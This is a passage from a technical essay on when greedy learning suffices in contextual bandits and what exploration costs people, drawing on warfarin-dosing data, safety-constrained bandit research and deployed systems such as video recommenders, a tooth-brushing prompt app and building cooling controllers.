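These contexts were simulated, so the results don't show how often real populations pass. Bastani and colleagues therefore also used medical datasets. They turned these into bandit problems as Bietti and colleagues did, and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the patients.

| Dataset | Actions | Features | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
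| EEG (electrical activity of the brain) | 2 | 14 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best, with no switch |
| Eye movements | 3 | 27 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best, with no switch |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heartbeat and contractions) | 3 | 35 | Greedy got stuck; Greedy-First did best |

On the cardiotocography data, Greedy-First did only slightly better than an algorithm that explores from the start, which suggests that nearly every run needed exploration. The eye-movement problem has the same number of actions and nearly as many features, yet the greedy algorithm did well on it. The size of a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether greedy learning will work. Switching to exploration doesn't always help, even after a correct alarm. On a fourth dataset, of warfarin doses, switching made Greedy-First do worse than the greedy algorithm.

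### Looking at the whole range of uncertainty

The smallest eigenvalue measures only how much data the system has in the direction where it has the least, and that direction may not affect any decision. Luo and Bayati (2023) developed a more detailed check in *Geometry-Aware Approaches for Balancing Performance and Theoretical Guarantees in Linear Bandits*. Their check uses the full set of weights that are plausible given the data. This set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is long in directions with little data and short in directions with a lot.

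The check compares the uncertainty about the best action with the uncertainty about the action the system chose. Suppose the system's estimate of the reward is accurate to within 0.02 for the chosen action and 0.10 for the best action. The greedy algorithm chose the action with the higher estimate, so the best action's reward can exceed the chosen action's by at most the two errors combined, or 0.12. If both estimates were accurate to within 0.02, the difference would be at most 0.04. Luo and Bayati divide the best action's uncertainty by the chosen action's and call the result the uncertainty ratio, which is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. A greedy system is at risk when this ratio is high, because it may be ignoring the best action for lack of data.

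The system can't calculate the ratio exactly because it doesn't know which action is best. Luo and Bayati instead derive a limit on regret that the system can compute from its past data. They use this limit to identify problems where the greedy algorithm does badly and to correct its course. The corrected algorithm has regret of at most about *d*√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. In their simulations on synthetic and real data, it kept most of the greedy algorithm's good performance.

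This approach also works when some treatments are best for nobody. The limit depends only on the chosen action and the best one, so a treatment that the data have clearly ruled out doesn't affect it, even if very few patients received that treatment. Luo and Bayati mention two earlier tests by Hamidi and Bayati that use less of the available information. One uses a confidence range for each action's reward. The other, designed for Thompson sampling, uses a single number that measures how thin the ellipsoid is.

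### Changing populations and wrong models

Greedy-First can be slow to detect that contexts have stopped varying, because its test adds up all the data since the beginning. Suppose an action's smallest eigenvalue grows by λ₀/2 per patient for 10,000 patients and then stops growing, because the clinic has begun to receive only one kind of patient. The eigenvalue stays at 5,000λ₀, and the threshold of λ₀*t*/4 reaches that level only at patient 20,000. If the system estimated λ₀ from its own early data and the eigenvalue grew steadily until the change, the test wouldn't detect the change until patient 80,000. A test that used only recent patients would detect it sooner but give more false alarms.

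A loss of variety does little damage if the system has already learned the right weights and they stay the same. It becomes dangerous if the treatments' effects also change, as when bacteria grow resistant to an antibiotic. The data matrix contains the patients' records but not their outcomes, so it doesn't change when a treatment's effect does. A greedy system may detect that a drug it uses has become worse, but it can't detect that a drug it has abandoned has become the better choice.

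Change can also help. For example, shifting demand can keep a greedy seller learning. The effect depends on whether the change gives the system new information about actions it had rejected.

Both tests also assume that the linear model is correct. Suppose a drug helps more with each year of age up to 60 and then becomes harmful. A system that gives it only to people between 20 and 60 collects data on varied ages, so the smallest eigenvalue grows steadily and the test detects no problem. But the system predicts the drug's effect on an 80-year-old only by extending a straight line fitted to younger patients. If another drug looked better for older people only because the system misjudged it in the same way, neither test would reveal the mistake.

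### What would settle it for one system

One way to check is to reweight the system's old results to estimate how well a different policy would have done, as the safety check for new films did. This requires results for the doses the other policy would give, and a greedy system may have none because it gives most doses with a probability of either 1 or 0.

Bietti and colleagues tested how useful each algorithm's records were for evaluating other methods. They used the records to estimate the performance of purely random choice, which they could also calculate exactly. The greedy algorithm's records gave poor estimates, while epsilon-greedy's gave much better ones, particularly on large datasets. Epsilon-greedy's records were therefore the most useful for judging alternatives, although it had the weakest results against the greedy algorithm in the contest.

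A hospital that wants to know whether its greedy system has settled on the wrong treatment needs results from patients whose treatment did not depend on the system's estimates. Records from an old randomised trial could provide them, if the patients and treatments were similar enough. Otherwise, the hospital has to choose treatments at random for some patients, which means exploring to find out whether exploration is necessary.

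Smaller mistakes take more patients to detect. The hospital needs about 350 patients on each treatment to distinguish a 70 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In the invented hospital, where the two doses worked for 50 and 90 per cent of carriers of the gene variant, about 20 carriers on each dose would be enough. If the hospital didn't know that the variant mattered, it would have to check many other groups as well, and would need more patients to avoid being misled by chance.

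## Whether less exploration means fewer harmful actions

Bastani and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm on the warfarin records of several thousand patients, and it gave fewer wrong doses than any of the exploring algorithms they tested. It never gave any patient the high dose. According to the paper, so few patients needed that dose that ignoring it led to fewer errors, over the patients available, than learning when to use it. With more patients, the exploring algorithms would eventually have done better than the greedy one.

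Warfarin prevents blood clots. A starting dose too low can lead to a stroke, and one too high can cause internal bleeding, but the simulation scored every wrong dose the same. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy algorithm would have done poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients had counted for more.

### Where the wrong doses came from

*Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* (Bastani and Bayati, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same records, gives more detail about the patients. The right dose is known for 5,528 of them because their doctors found it by adjusting the dose over several weeks. Doctors normally start everyone on a medium dose of 5 milligrams a day, which is right for 54 per cent of patients. A third need a low dose, and 13 per cent, about 700 people, need a high one.

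Bastani and Bayati tested their own exploring algorithm, the LASSO Bandit, which is designed for long records in which only a few entries matter. The last two columns show how many patients in each group got the right starting dose.

| Dose needed | Share of patients | LASSO Bandit | Doctors' usual start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 33% | 57% | 0% |
| Medium | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| High | 13% | 7% | 0% |

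The algorithm was right for about 65 per cent of patients and the doctors' rule for 54 per cent. The algorithm gave the right dose to about 1,100 patients the rule got wrong, and a wrong dose to about 500 the rule got right. About 40 others needed a low dose and got a high one, or the reverse, which can't happen under the doctors' rule because it starts everyone on a medium dose.

Few of those 500 wrong doses can have been deliberate experiments. The LASSO Bandit makes its forced trials on a fixed schedule, and Bastani and Bayati prove that it makes at most 6*Kq* ln *T* of them, where *K* is the number of doses, *q* is a setting and *T* is the number of patients. With *q* at 1, the value they used in their synthetic tests, the limit is about 155 forced trials among 5,528 patients, spread over all three doses. Most of the wrong doses must therefore have been the ones the algorithm estimated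 to be best at the time. Without forced trials, it would still have given those doses, and it might have given more wrong ones because its estimates would have been worse.

Exploring also did little for the people who needed the high dose. The algorithm gave 90 per cent of them the medium dose and 3 per cent the low one, and only about a third of its high doses went to patients who needed one. Their records may contain too little information to identify them. That would also explain why Bastani and colleagues call the high dose best for "a very small number of patients" when 13 per cent needed it.

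### When trials of a rare dose pay for themselves

Suppose only 2 per cent of patients need the high dose, and a greedy system never gives it but gets everyone else's dose right. To learn who needs it, an exploring system gives the high dose to 100 patients at random. It is the wrong dose for 98 of them. The greedy system would have given 2 of the 100 a wrong dose, so the trials result in 96 more wrong doses.

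If the exploring system doses everyone correctly after the first 100 patients, it avoids 2 wrong doses in every 100 later patients. It therefore takes 4,800 more patients to make up for the 96 extra wrong doses it gave while exploring. By then, each system has treated 4,900 people and given 98 wrong doses. The exploring system gave all of its wrong doses within the first 100 patients, to people who would have been fine on their usual dose. The greedy system's wrong doses are spread over the whole period, and all went to people who needed the high dose.

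If missing a needed high dose is five times as bad as giving one unnecessarily, the trials cause a net 98 − 2 × 5 = 88 units of harm. They later prevent 10 units per 100 patients, so 880 patients are enough to offset that harm. If a missed high dose were more than 49 times as bad, the trials would cause no net harm. But giving the high dose to everyone would then be better than giving it to nobody, so a greedy system with accurate estimates would use it without any rule for exploring.

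In the real records, 13 per cent of patients need the high dose. If all mistakes are equally bad, 100 random trials add 74 wrong doses, and perfect dosing prevents that many after about 570 patients. But if the system could recognise only one in ten of the people who need the high dose, this would take about 5,700 patients, more than the dataset contains. The greedy algorithm would then give fewer wrong doses overall, even though it never gave the high dose to the hundreds of people who needed it.

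It also matters which patients are chosen for the trials. In the 2 per cent example, if a system could use the records to find 100 patients of whom 20 needed the high dose, the same number of trials would add only 60 wrong doses, and the wrong doses avoided among 3,000 later patients would offset them.

### What each kind of guarantee covers

Varied contexts and safety limits can both reduce harmful trials, but the proofs behind them bound different things.

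| | Greedy learning with covariate diversity | Limit on the running total | Limit on each action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main assumptions | Two actions, linear rewards, varied and roughly symmetric contexts | Linear rewards, a baseline of known performance | Linear rewards, a baseline action known to be safe |
| What the proof bounds | How fast total regret grows | The total shortfall against the baseline, at every round | The expected shortfall of every single action |
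| Harm it still permits | Many early mistakes | Very bad results for a few people | Rare injuries that the average reward hides |
| How it fails | If contexts vary too little, it may drop the better action for good | It may delay the better action for a long time | It may need many cautious steps to show that the better action is safe |

Kazerouni and colleagues studied the limit on the running total in problems with contexts. They imagine a manager who lets a learning system handle some of a company's customers as long as the losses stay below a threshold. The system has to stay below it long enough for the manager to see whether it is worth keeping. Wu and colleagues likewise describe their purpose as maintaining revenue. Such a limit protects the organisation that runs the system, but it protects patients or customers only as a group.

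The safety guarantee has the advantage of holding, with high probability, from the first decision, whereas the diversity theorem guarantees nothing for the first million patients. But safety limits can leave it just as unclear how soon patients will benefit. For records of ten numbers, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a 10 per cent limit, Kazerouni and colleagues' bound on the number of baseline rounds can be several million.

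In the warfarin problem, a limit on each action could lead to the same result as the greedy algorithm. The medium dose is right for 54 per cent of patients, so if no dose could be more than 10 per cent worse than that, each would need at least a 48.6 per cent chance of being right. For a typical patient, the high dose has a 13 per cent chance. The system could give it only to patients whose records indicated a chance near one-half, and without trials it would have no data to identify them. A 10 per cent limit on the running total would allow a high-dose trial after every nine medium doses, even if the system assumed the high dose would be wrong.

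A system could do better with finer steps. Moradipari and colleagues rely on small changes to a safe action, and doctors do something similar when they adjust a patient's warfarin. They start with a middle dose, measure how the blood responds, and change the dose slowly. We know the right doses in the dataset only because doctors explored this way.

### When the records are misleading

Both approaches can fail if the system starts with biased data. In the invented hospital, misleading records from a healthier clinic led the greedy system to give the higher dose to about 800 non-carriers before that dose's average result fell to the standard dose's 75 per cent.

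A 10 per cent limit on each action would have required a success rate of 67.5 per cent. If the system counted the old records as valid evidence, the lower end of its confidence range would still have been about 73 per cent after those 800 patients, so the limit would not have prevented any of the harmful doses. Confidence ranges account for chance, but not for records from the wrong population.

When the data are sound but scarce, a safety check can help a greedy learner. Khezeli and Bitar's *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm that mixes random alternatives into the baseline action, in proportions small enough to be safe. As results come in, it adds actions that are very likely to beat the baseline. When it exploits, it takes the greedy action only if the lower end of that action's confidence range is above the safety threshold, because the action that looks best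 may still be unsafe if little is known about it.

Differences between patients help a greedy learner but can make a safety limit harder to apply. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) extends a safe UCB method to problems with contexts, but it has to assume that every round offers at least one safe action. It also assumes that the system's random choices during the initial period are safe. Neither assumption would hold if a clinic saw a patient for whom none of the available drugs was safe.

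### An action that is bad for everyone

Suppose a new drug is worse than the standard one for every patient. The diversity theorem requires each action to be best for some people, so it doesn't cover this case, but a greedy system could still do well. If the system started with accurate or pessimistic estimates of the new drug, it would never use it, and nobody would be harmed. If it started with optimistic estimates, it would give patients the new drug until their results showed that it was worse.

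Greedy-First does worse in this case. It eventually switches to forced exploration, which gives the bad drug to more patients unless someone removes the drug from the list. That person must already know enough to tell a bad drug from a good one with poor early results.

A limit on each action works well here, as long as the system has no misleading records. If the drug falls below the limit, a system with a correct safety check will almost certainly never use it. If the drug is slightly worse than the standard one but within the limit, the system may still try it.

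### A missing experiment

A direct test would run a greedy learner and a safety-limited one on the same patients and count the people each harmed. No such experiment appears to have been published. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Protected Subspace* (2020) comes close by testing a constrained method on warfarin data, but it compares that method with epsilon-greedy, which explores deliberately, and reports regret instead of harmful doses. Kazerouni and colleagues counted how often ordinary UCB broke their safety limit, but they didn't test a greedy learner.

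*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) calls a safety limit essential in real phase I trials, the early trials that establish which doses people can tolerate, and notes that earlier bandit studies of dose-finding had not explicitly included one.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the warfarin records. These contain the right dose for each patient, so researchers could count any algorithm's overdoses and underdoses separately and mark which ones were deliberate trials.

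### Who bears the cost

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats the burden of exploration on current users as an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues drew attention to the ethics of systems that automatically experiment on people. They considered the questions urgent because such systems were reaching transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on, and warned that some common safeguards might not work well against the risks. Raghavan and colleagues summarise the worry as the possibility that some people or groups may bear too much of the burden of exploration and get too little of the benefit.

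But a system that doesn't experiment can also impose risks on people without their consent. *Clinical Research* (2015), a blog post from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that running an experiment is sometimes more ethical than following intuition and imposing an untested change on everyone. It calls the opposite instinct the "A/B illusion", after the A/B tests in which companies show two versions of a product to different users. The invented hospital's greedy system gave 800 people an unsuitable dose without anyone calling it an experiment. A trial on 200 random patients would have given that dose to about 160 non-carriers. Their results, judged separately from the old records, would very probably have exposed the mistake.

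### How a majority's data can hurt a minority

Raghavan and colleagues show that the burden of exploration can shift between groups. In their example, an app sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges, and nobody knows which is faster. The majority group makes up 95 per cent of drivers and can reach only the top bridge. Within the minority group, 95 per cent can reach only the bottom bridge and 5 per cent can use either.

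If the app uses a UCB method on everyone, it soon collects far more data about the top bridge than the bottom one. Because it is less certain about the bottom bridge, it tends to send drivers who have a choice that way to learn more. If it served only the minority, most of its data would come from the bottom bridge, and it would send the drivers with a choice over the top. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority when the top bridge is faster and helps it when the bottom bridge is faster.

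In the harmful case, the minority's regret grows like √*T* when the app serves everyone, but stays below a constant when it serves only the minority. In the other case, the reverse is true. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve the lower regret in both cases. If each bridge is equally likely to be the faster one, the minority's regret grows like √*T* on average under every algorithm, whether or not it uses the majority's data.

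The loss in this example is tiny, though. The proof sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√*T*, which is 0.001 units of reward for a million drivers. About 2,500 of them have a choice, so even if they all took the slower bridge, they would lose only 2.5 units in total. With a much larger difference, the app would soon learn which bridge was faster. The result proves that more data can hurt a group, but it doesn't show that the harm is large in any real system.

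The example also shows that deliberate exploration can be wasteful. For every minority driver who has a choice, 19 others have to use the bottom bridge, so the app would learn about that bridge without sending anyone there on purpose. A UCB method adds a bonus to an uncertain action's estimated value even if the missing data will soon arrive without exploration.

The problem nearly disappears for a greedy learner when contexts are varied. Raghavan and colleagues assume the same conditions as in their later work on total regret, including one shared list of weights. They prove that the greedy algorithm's minority regret, averaged over the possible weights, is at most a slowly growing factor times that of any other algorithm, whether that algorithm serves everyone or only the minority.

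The shared weights are a strong assumption when the groups are patients, because they imply that a treatment with a given description has the same average effect in both groups and that a single policy is best for everyone. Suppose the invented hospital's records did not show which patients carry the gene variant. The standard dose works for 70 per cent of all patients and the higher dose for 66 per cent, so any system that learned the averages correctly would give everyone the standard dose. Carriers would get the dose that is worse for them, however much the system explored with those records.

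### Individuals whom the average hides

So far, a harmful trial action has meant one that gives someone a worse chance of a good outcome. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm through what would actually have happened to each person. A treatment *a* harms a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference treatment *a*′. Write *Y*(*a*) for the outcome under *a*. For patients with record *x*, the harm rate is the share who are harmed:

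HR(*x*; *a*, *a*′) = Pr( *Y*(*a*) < *Y*(*a*′) | *x* )

The harm value also counts how much they lose, with zero for everyone who isn't harmed:

HQ(*x*; *a*, *a*′) = E[ max(*Y*(*a*′) − *Y*(*a*), 0) | *x* ]

In one illustration, four patients choose between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each point it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and cuts the average harm rate from one-half to one-quarter. A system that maximised the total would choose surgery at both points, gaining one unit but doubling the harm rate.

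The same distinction matters when counting the patients harmed at the invented hospital. Its exploring system gave the higher dose to 160 non-carriers. That dose works for 60 per cent of non-carriers and the standard dose for 75 per cent, so there were 24 fewer good outcomes. The number of people harmed could be anywhere from 24 to 64. It would be 24 if the higher dose helped nobody for whom the standard dose would not have worked, and 64 if it helped 40 such people. The higher dose can also harm individual carriers because, although it is better for them on average, up to one in ten might have done well only on the standard dose.

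No trial can settle this by giving each patient one dose, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. Li and colleagues therefore assume a value for ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

HR = Φ( (*r*′ − *r*) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where *r* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under *a*, *r*′ and σ′ are the same for *a*′, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose a new treatment is better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24 per cent if the outcomes are unrelated, 16 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. The data fit all three equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

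The method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then learns the policy that maximises the result. The test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The table shows the estimates with ρ at zero.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Random choice | 3.36 | 34% |
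| Learned for outcome alone | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned with a harm penalty, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Learned with a harm penalty, β = 7 | 5.10 | 7% |

The method learned all three policies from existing records, so it took no exploratory actions. The policy optimised only for outcome still left an estimated 27 per cent of patients worse off than the reference treatment would have. The treatments in the records had an even higher harm rate, so continuing existing practice would not have been safer.

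Li and colleagues describe the outcomes with a penalty as comparable to those without one, but that overstates the similarity, since these two penalties reduced the outcome by 12 and 16 per cent. Their check on ρ is also less reassuring than it looks, because the estimated harm rate of the policy learned for outcome alone is exactly the same for all three values of ρ, although by their formula it should normally change.

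The method also needs records that cover the treatments well across different kinds of patient, and it assumes that nothing missing from the records influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. Old records can therefore show the harm rate of a drug combination that doctors have used widely. A new drug has no such records, so its harm rate stays unknown until some patients have taken it.

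## What systems in use have shown

A few organisations have let systems try uncertain actions on real users or equipment and have published the results. The best-documented systems recommend videos, send health prompts and cool buildings. A bad trial in any of these systems usually does little harm, so they provide better evidence about the benefits of exploration than about its dangers.

Few working systems learn from each result before they act again, although the theory usually assumes that they do. Most are retrained in batches, with anything from hours to months between updates. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that most industrial recommenders train in batches on recorded data, and that engineers release an updated model once or several times a day. The cooling system described below updated once a day, and one of the health apps once a week.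 Companies usually release language models as fixed versions and use newly collected data to train a later one.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes online from offline algorithms by who benefits. An online algorithm improves decisions for its current users, while an offline one uses existing data to improve a future deployment. An online system can choose actions at random at any time, but it cannot learn from them until its next update, so everyone it serves in the meantime is exposed to the same mistakes. The gap between updates lets engineers check each new version before releasing it.

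### Video recommendations

Su and colleagues tested exploration at Google on one of the world's largest short-video platforms. They compared systems that explore with the platform's production system, which has no explicit exploration.

An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the benefit, because both groups of users share the same videos, and a video that the exploring system discovers can also become popular in the other group. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5 per cent of users saw only 5 per cent of the videos.

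Their first exploring system reserved some slots for new and rarely watched videos that resembled what the user had watched, and the production system filled the rest. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it no longer qualified for a reserved slot. The researchers counted only the interactions after that point, so a video could not score well just because the system had promoted it.

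With exploration, more than twice as many videos received over 100 positive interactions within a week. About 50 per cent more videos passed 10,000 within three months, and the increase was similar for one million and ten million. The gap grew partly because creators in the exploring group produced more successful videos.

To test whether having more successful videos makes viewers more satisfied, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The more videos they hid, the further the number of satisfied daily users fell, as estimated by a model based on surveys. They infer that enlarging the supply through exploration would raise satisfaction, but acknowledge that the benefit may level off. Hiding established favourites may also lower satisfaction more than adding unknown videos would raise it.

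Another of their experiments tested the value of exploration more directly. One model learned only from users of the greedy system, and the other only from users of a system that explored with Thompson sampling. Both models then served a further set of users greedily, so they differed only in what they had learned. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied users better, and its lead grew over three months. This comes close to measuring the lasting harm of learning without deliberate exploration.

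This platform serves billions of people, presumably with very different tastes, and its recommender still benefited from deliberate trials, which suggests that varied contexts did not fully replace exploration here. The result is consistent with the theorem of Bastani and colleagues, which covers two fixed actions. On this platform, new videos arrive all the time, and a greedy system may never show one to the people who would like it.

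The exploring system typically handles only about 1 to 5 per cent of traffic in such tests. The share of exploratory recommendations within that traffic is harder to state, because Su and colleagues do not say how many slots they reserved for exploration, and Thompson sampling slightly changes the score of every candidate video.

They also ran an ordinary A/B test of Thompson sampling for six weeks, with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each group. Positive interactions with new videos rose by between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent, depending on the age of the videos, as did the number of satisfied users. Other tests of this kind often show no change or even a fall in engagement, because users see more videos they may not like. As a safeguard, the researchers kept the overall user experience roughly neutral. Because this limits only the average effect, some viewers may still have been worse off, and the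 researchers do not say how many.

Exploration could help viewers by showing them something new or by giving the recommender better data. *PIE* (2023) reports a four-week test on Facebook Watch that separated these effects by using four groups:

- Group 1 saw no exploratory videos, and its recommender learned nothing from exploration.
- Group 2 saw exploratory videos, but its recommender did not learn from the results.
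- Group 3 saw none, but its recommender learned from exploration data.
- Group 4 saw exploratory videos, and its recommender learned from the results.

The main measure was the number of strong connections between viewers and video creators. It was 3.5 per cent higher in group 4 than in group 1, while groups 2 and 3 each gained at most 0.55 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore went to viewers who took part in the trials and whose recommender learned from those trials. This eases the worry that some users put up with exploration for the benefit of others, at least over four weeks. On Google's platform, the benefit of exploratory data to users who saw no trials kept growing for three months.

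*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which handles the whole cycle of exploring, recording results, learning and deploying new policies. Clicks rose by 25 to 30 per cent in two live deployments that recommended content, and revenue rose by 18 per cent in another that chose what to show on a landing page. These gains come from the whole cycle, including matching content to context, so they don't show how much exploration contributed.

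### Health prompts

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient got an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before the patient's usual brushing time, the system decided whether to send a prompt.

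The context included the time of day, how well the patient had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was the number of seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty when another prompt might make later ones less effective.

The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling, but its designers kept the probability of sending a prompt between 20 and 80 per cent. Even if the data clearly showed that a prompt was useless, the system would still send one a fifth of the time. On average, at least 28 of each patient's 140 decisions therefore went against the current estimates, for a total of about 2,000 exploratory actions across the 72 patients with usable data.

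*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives two reasons for this much randomness. It lets the system keep learning and gives researchers enough data to measure the effects of prompts afterwards. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes an app that encourages physical activity, says such limits also prevent the algorithm from locking itself into one policy.

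A permanent minimum of 20 per cent makes regret grow linearly over time. This matters little in a short trial that is partly meant to improve the next version of the app, but in a permanent service the losses would keep adding up.

The system had little data to learn from, because only about 25 patients took part at a time and each weekly update added only about 350 results. Trella and colleagues therefore fitted one model to all the patients, although they expected patients to respond differently from one another. In later simulations based on the trial, good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds per session with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each patient.

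They also checked whether the system had really learned when prompts help. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. If the simulated estimates resembled the real ones, the apparent learning could have been chance. The table shows three of the situations.

| Time | Recent brushing | Prompts in the past week | Opened app the day before | Estimated effect of a prompt | Probably chance? |
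| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evening | About 28 seconds | 20% of the time | No | Helpful | No |
| Morning | About 100 seconds | 45% of the time | Yes | Not helpful | No |
| Morning | About 28 seconds | 45% of the time | No | Helpful | Yes |

The system therefore learned something useful in some situations, despite having little data. But everyone in the trial used the same learning system, so the trial cannot show whether they brushed better than they would have with a greedy system or a fixed schedule. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

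To protect the patients, staff checked every day whether anyone was due to receive too many or too few prompts. MiWaves, an app to help young adults reduce their cannabis use, had similar automatic checks. Its 30-day trial included 122 people and used the same probability limits of 20 and 80 per cent. In 2026, Trella and colleagues reported that monitoring never detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits in either trial.

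The failures found in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials came from ordinary software faults. The Oralytics learning service went down twice, affecting 23 patients the first time and 24 the second. The app then used the last schedule of prompts it had saved. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, a mismatch in the participant list gave one person the decision intended for another. A later analysis of Oralytics data, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), excluded ten participants because synchronisation problems had caused messages to arrive outside the 70-day period.

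The daily checks counted prompts, which is a crude measure of harm. A needless prompt may annoy someone or teach them to ignore the next one, even when the total stays within every limit. The simulations can't measure this harm either, because Trella and colleagues built them on the assumption that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse.

### Cooling buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learning system in two places: a university campus, and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings for the plant that chills the water used for cooling. It worked as follows:

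1. The system generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules about permitted actions.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. The spread of the networks' predictions served as a measure of uncertainty.
3. The system discarded every combination that might break a limit once it had added a margin for uncertainty.
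4. In normal operation, it added a similar margin to the predicted energy use and picked the combination with the lowest total.
5. In a share ε of its decisions, it explored instead. It subtracted the margin and then chose at random, with lower totals more likely.

Suppose the system predicts that one combination will use 100 kilowatts, give or take 2, and another 103, give or take 10. In normal operation, it adds the uncertainty to each prediction, getting 102 and 113, and picks the first combination because its total is lower. When it explores, it subtracts the uncertainty instead, getting 98 and 93, so it is more likely to pick the second. The safety check is equally cautious in both cases.

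The engineers wrote fixed rules for how many chillers to run and let the system learn the other decisions. Each chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours, to avoid wear, so a wrong choice about the number of chillers would have lasted much longer than a wrong water temperature. The building's own control software could also change an unsafe action before it reached the equipment.

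The learning system and the existing controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found that the learning system used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed building. Engineers had tuned the existing controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

The learning system broke the limits on measurements about as often as the existing controller did, so by this measure it added no obvious harm. Some of the breaches occurred because the limits were too strict for either controller to meet. The figures cover all the learning system's decisions together, so they don't show whether its exploratory decisions broke the limits more often.

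Overly strict limits also caused problems. Sometimes they ruled out every combination. In other cases, they stopped the learning system from taking actions it would otherwise have chosen, even though the existing controller was taking those same actions. The engineers relaxed the limits after discussing them with the people who ran the buildings.

The project also showed that a system can learn little from data in which the actions don't vary. The existing controller followed fixed rules, and many settings never changed in its records. Models trained on those records often predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather and not from the settings. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the learning system, although they had about ten times as much from the existing controller.

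This is good evidence that varied actions matter, but weaker evidence that exploration has to be deliberate, because a greedy learner would also have changed its settings as its estimates changed. Luo and colleagues did not test a greedy learner, because the experiments were too short and the weather varied too much to compare several versions.

The developers of the algorithm tested in the two buildings describe it as similar to one that Google used to cool its data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, however, because the controller may have relied on prediction alone. It also classes the two building tests as field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

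### Harms that go uncounted

Operators rarely publish how many people fared worse because of a trial action. In the simulated film recommender, researchers could check every policy against its safety limit because they knew the true value of every film. Operators of a live service know only how people responded to what it showed them.

An operator could still estimate the harm to groups, but it would have to record, for each action, whether that action looked best at the time and how likely the system was to choose it. It could then compare the results of exploratory and ordinary actions in similar contexts to estimate how much harm exploration did on average. The Oralytics team saved the selection probabilities, so it could make this comparison for its prompts, but it could not identify the individual patients whom a prompt had harmed.

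Unlike the video platforms, few operators run a greedy version of their system alongside the exploring one. Without that comparison, a good result shows that the system worked with exploration, but not that it needed exploration. Published cases are also probably more favourable than typical ones, because companies have little reason to publicise a trial that annoyed customers or damaged equipment.

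None of these systems chose between treatments that could kill a patient. The cooling engineers prevented their system from making even a two-hour mistake, so the good record of these projects is partly due to the limits designers placed on what the systems could try.

### Language models

A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. If the developer records which answers people prefer and trains a later version on them, this variety serves as exploration, even though no answer was chosen in order to learn from it. The variety depends partly on a setting called temperature, and a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common.

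Training can shrink this source of trials. Suppose a model gives one kind of explanation to 90 per cent of users and a clearer kind to the other 10 per cent. If early ratings happen to favour the first kind, training makes the second rarer, and the next version collects less of the data that could correct the mistake. The system can therefore fall into the greedy trap gradually, over several versions, even though each version still samples its answers at random.

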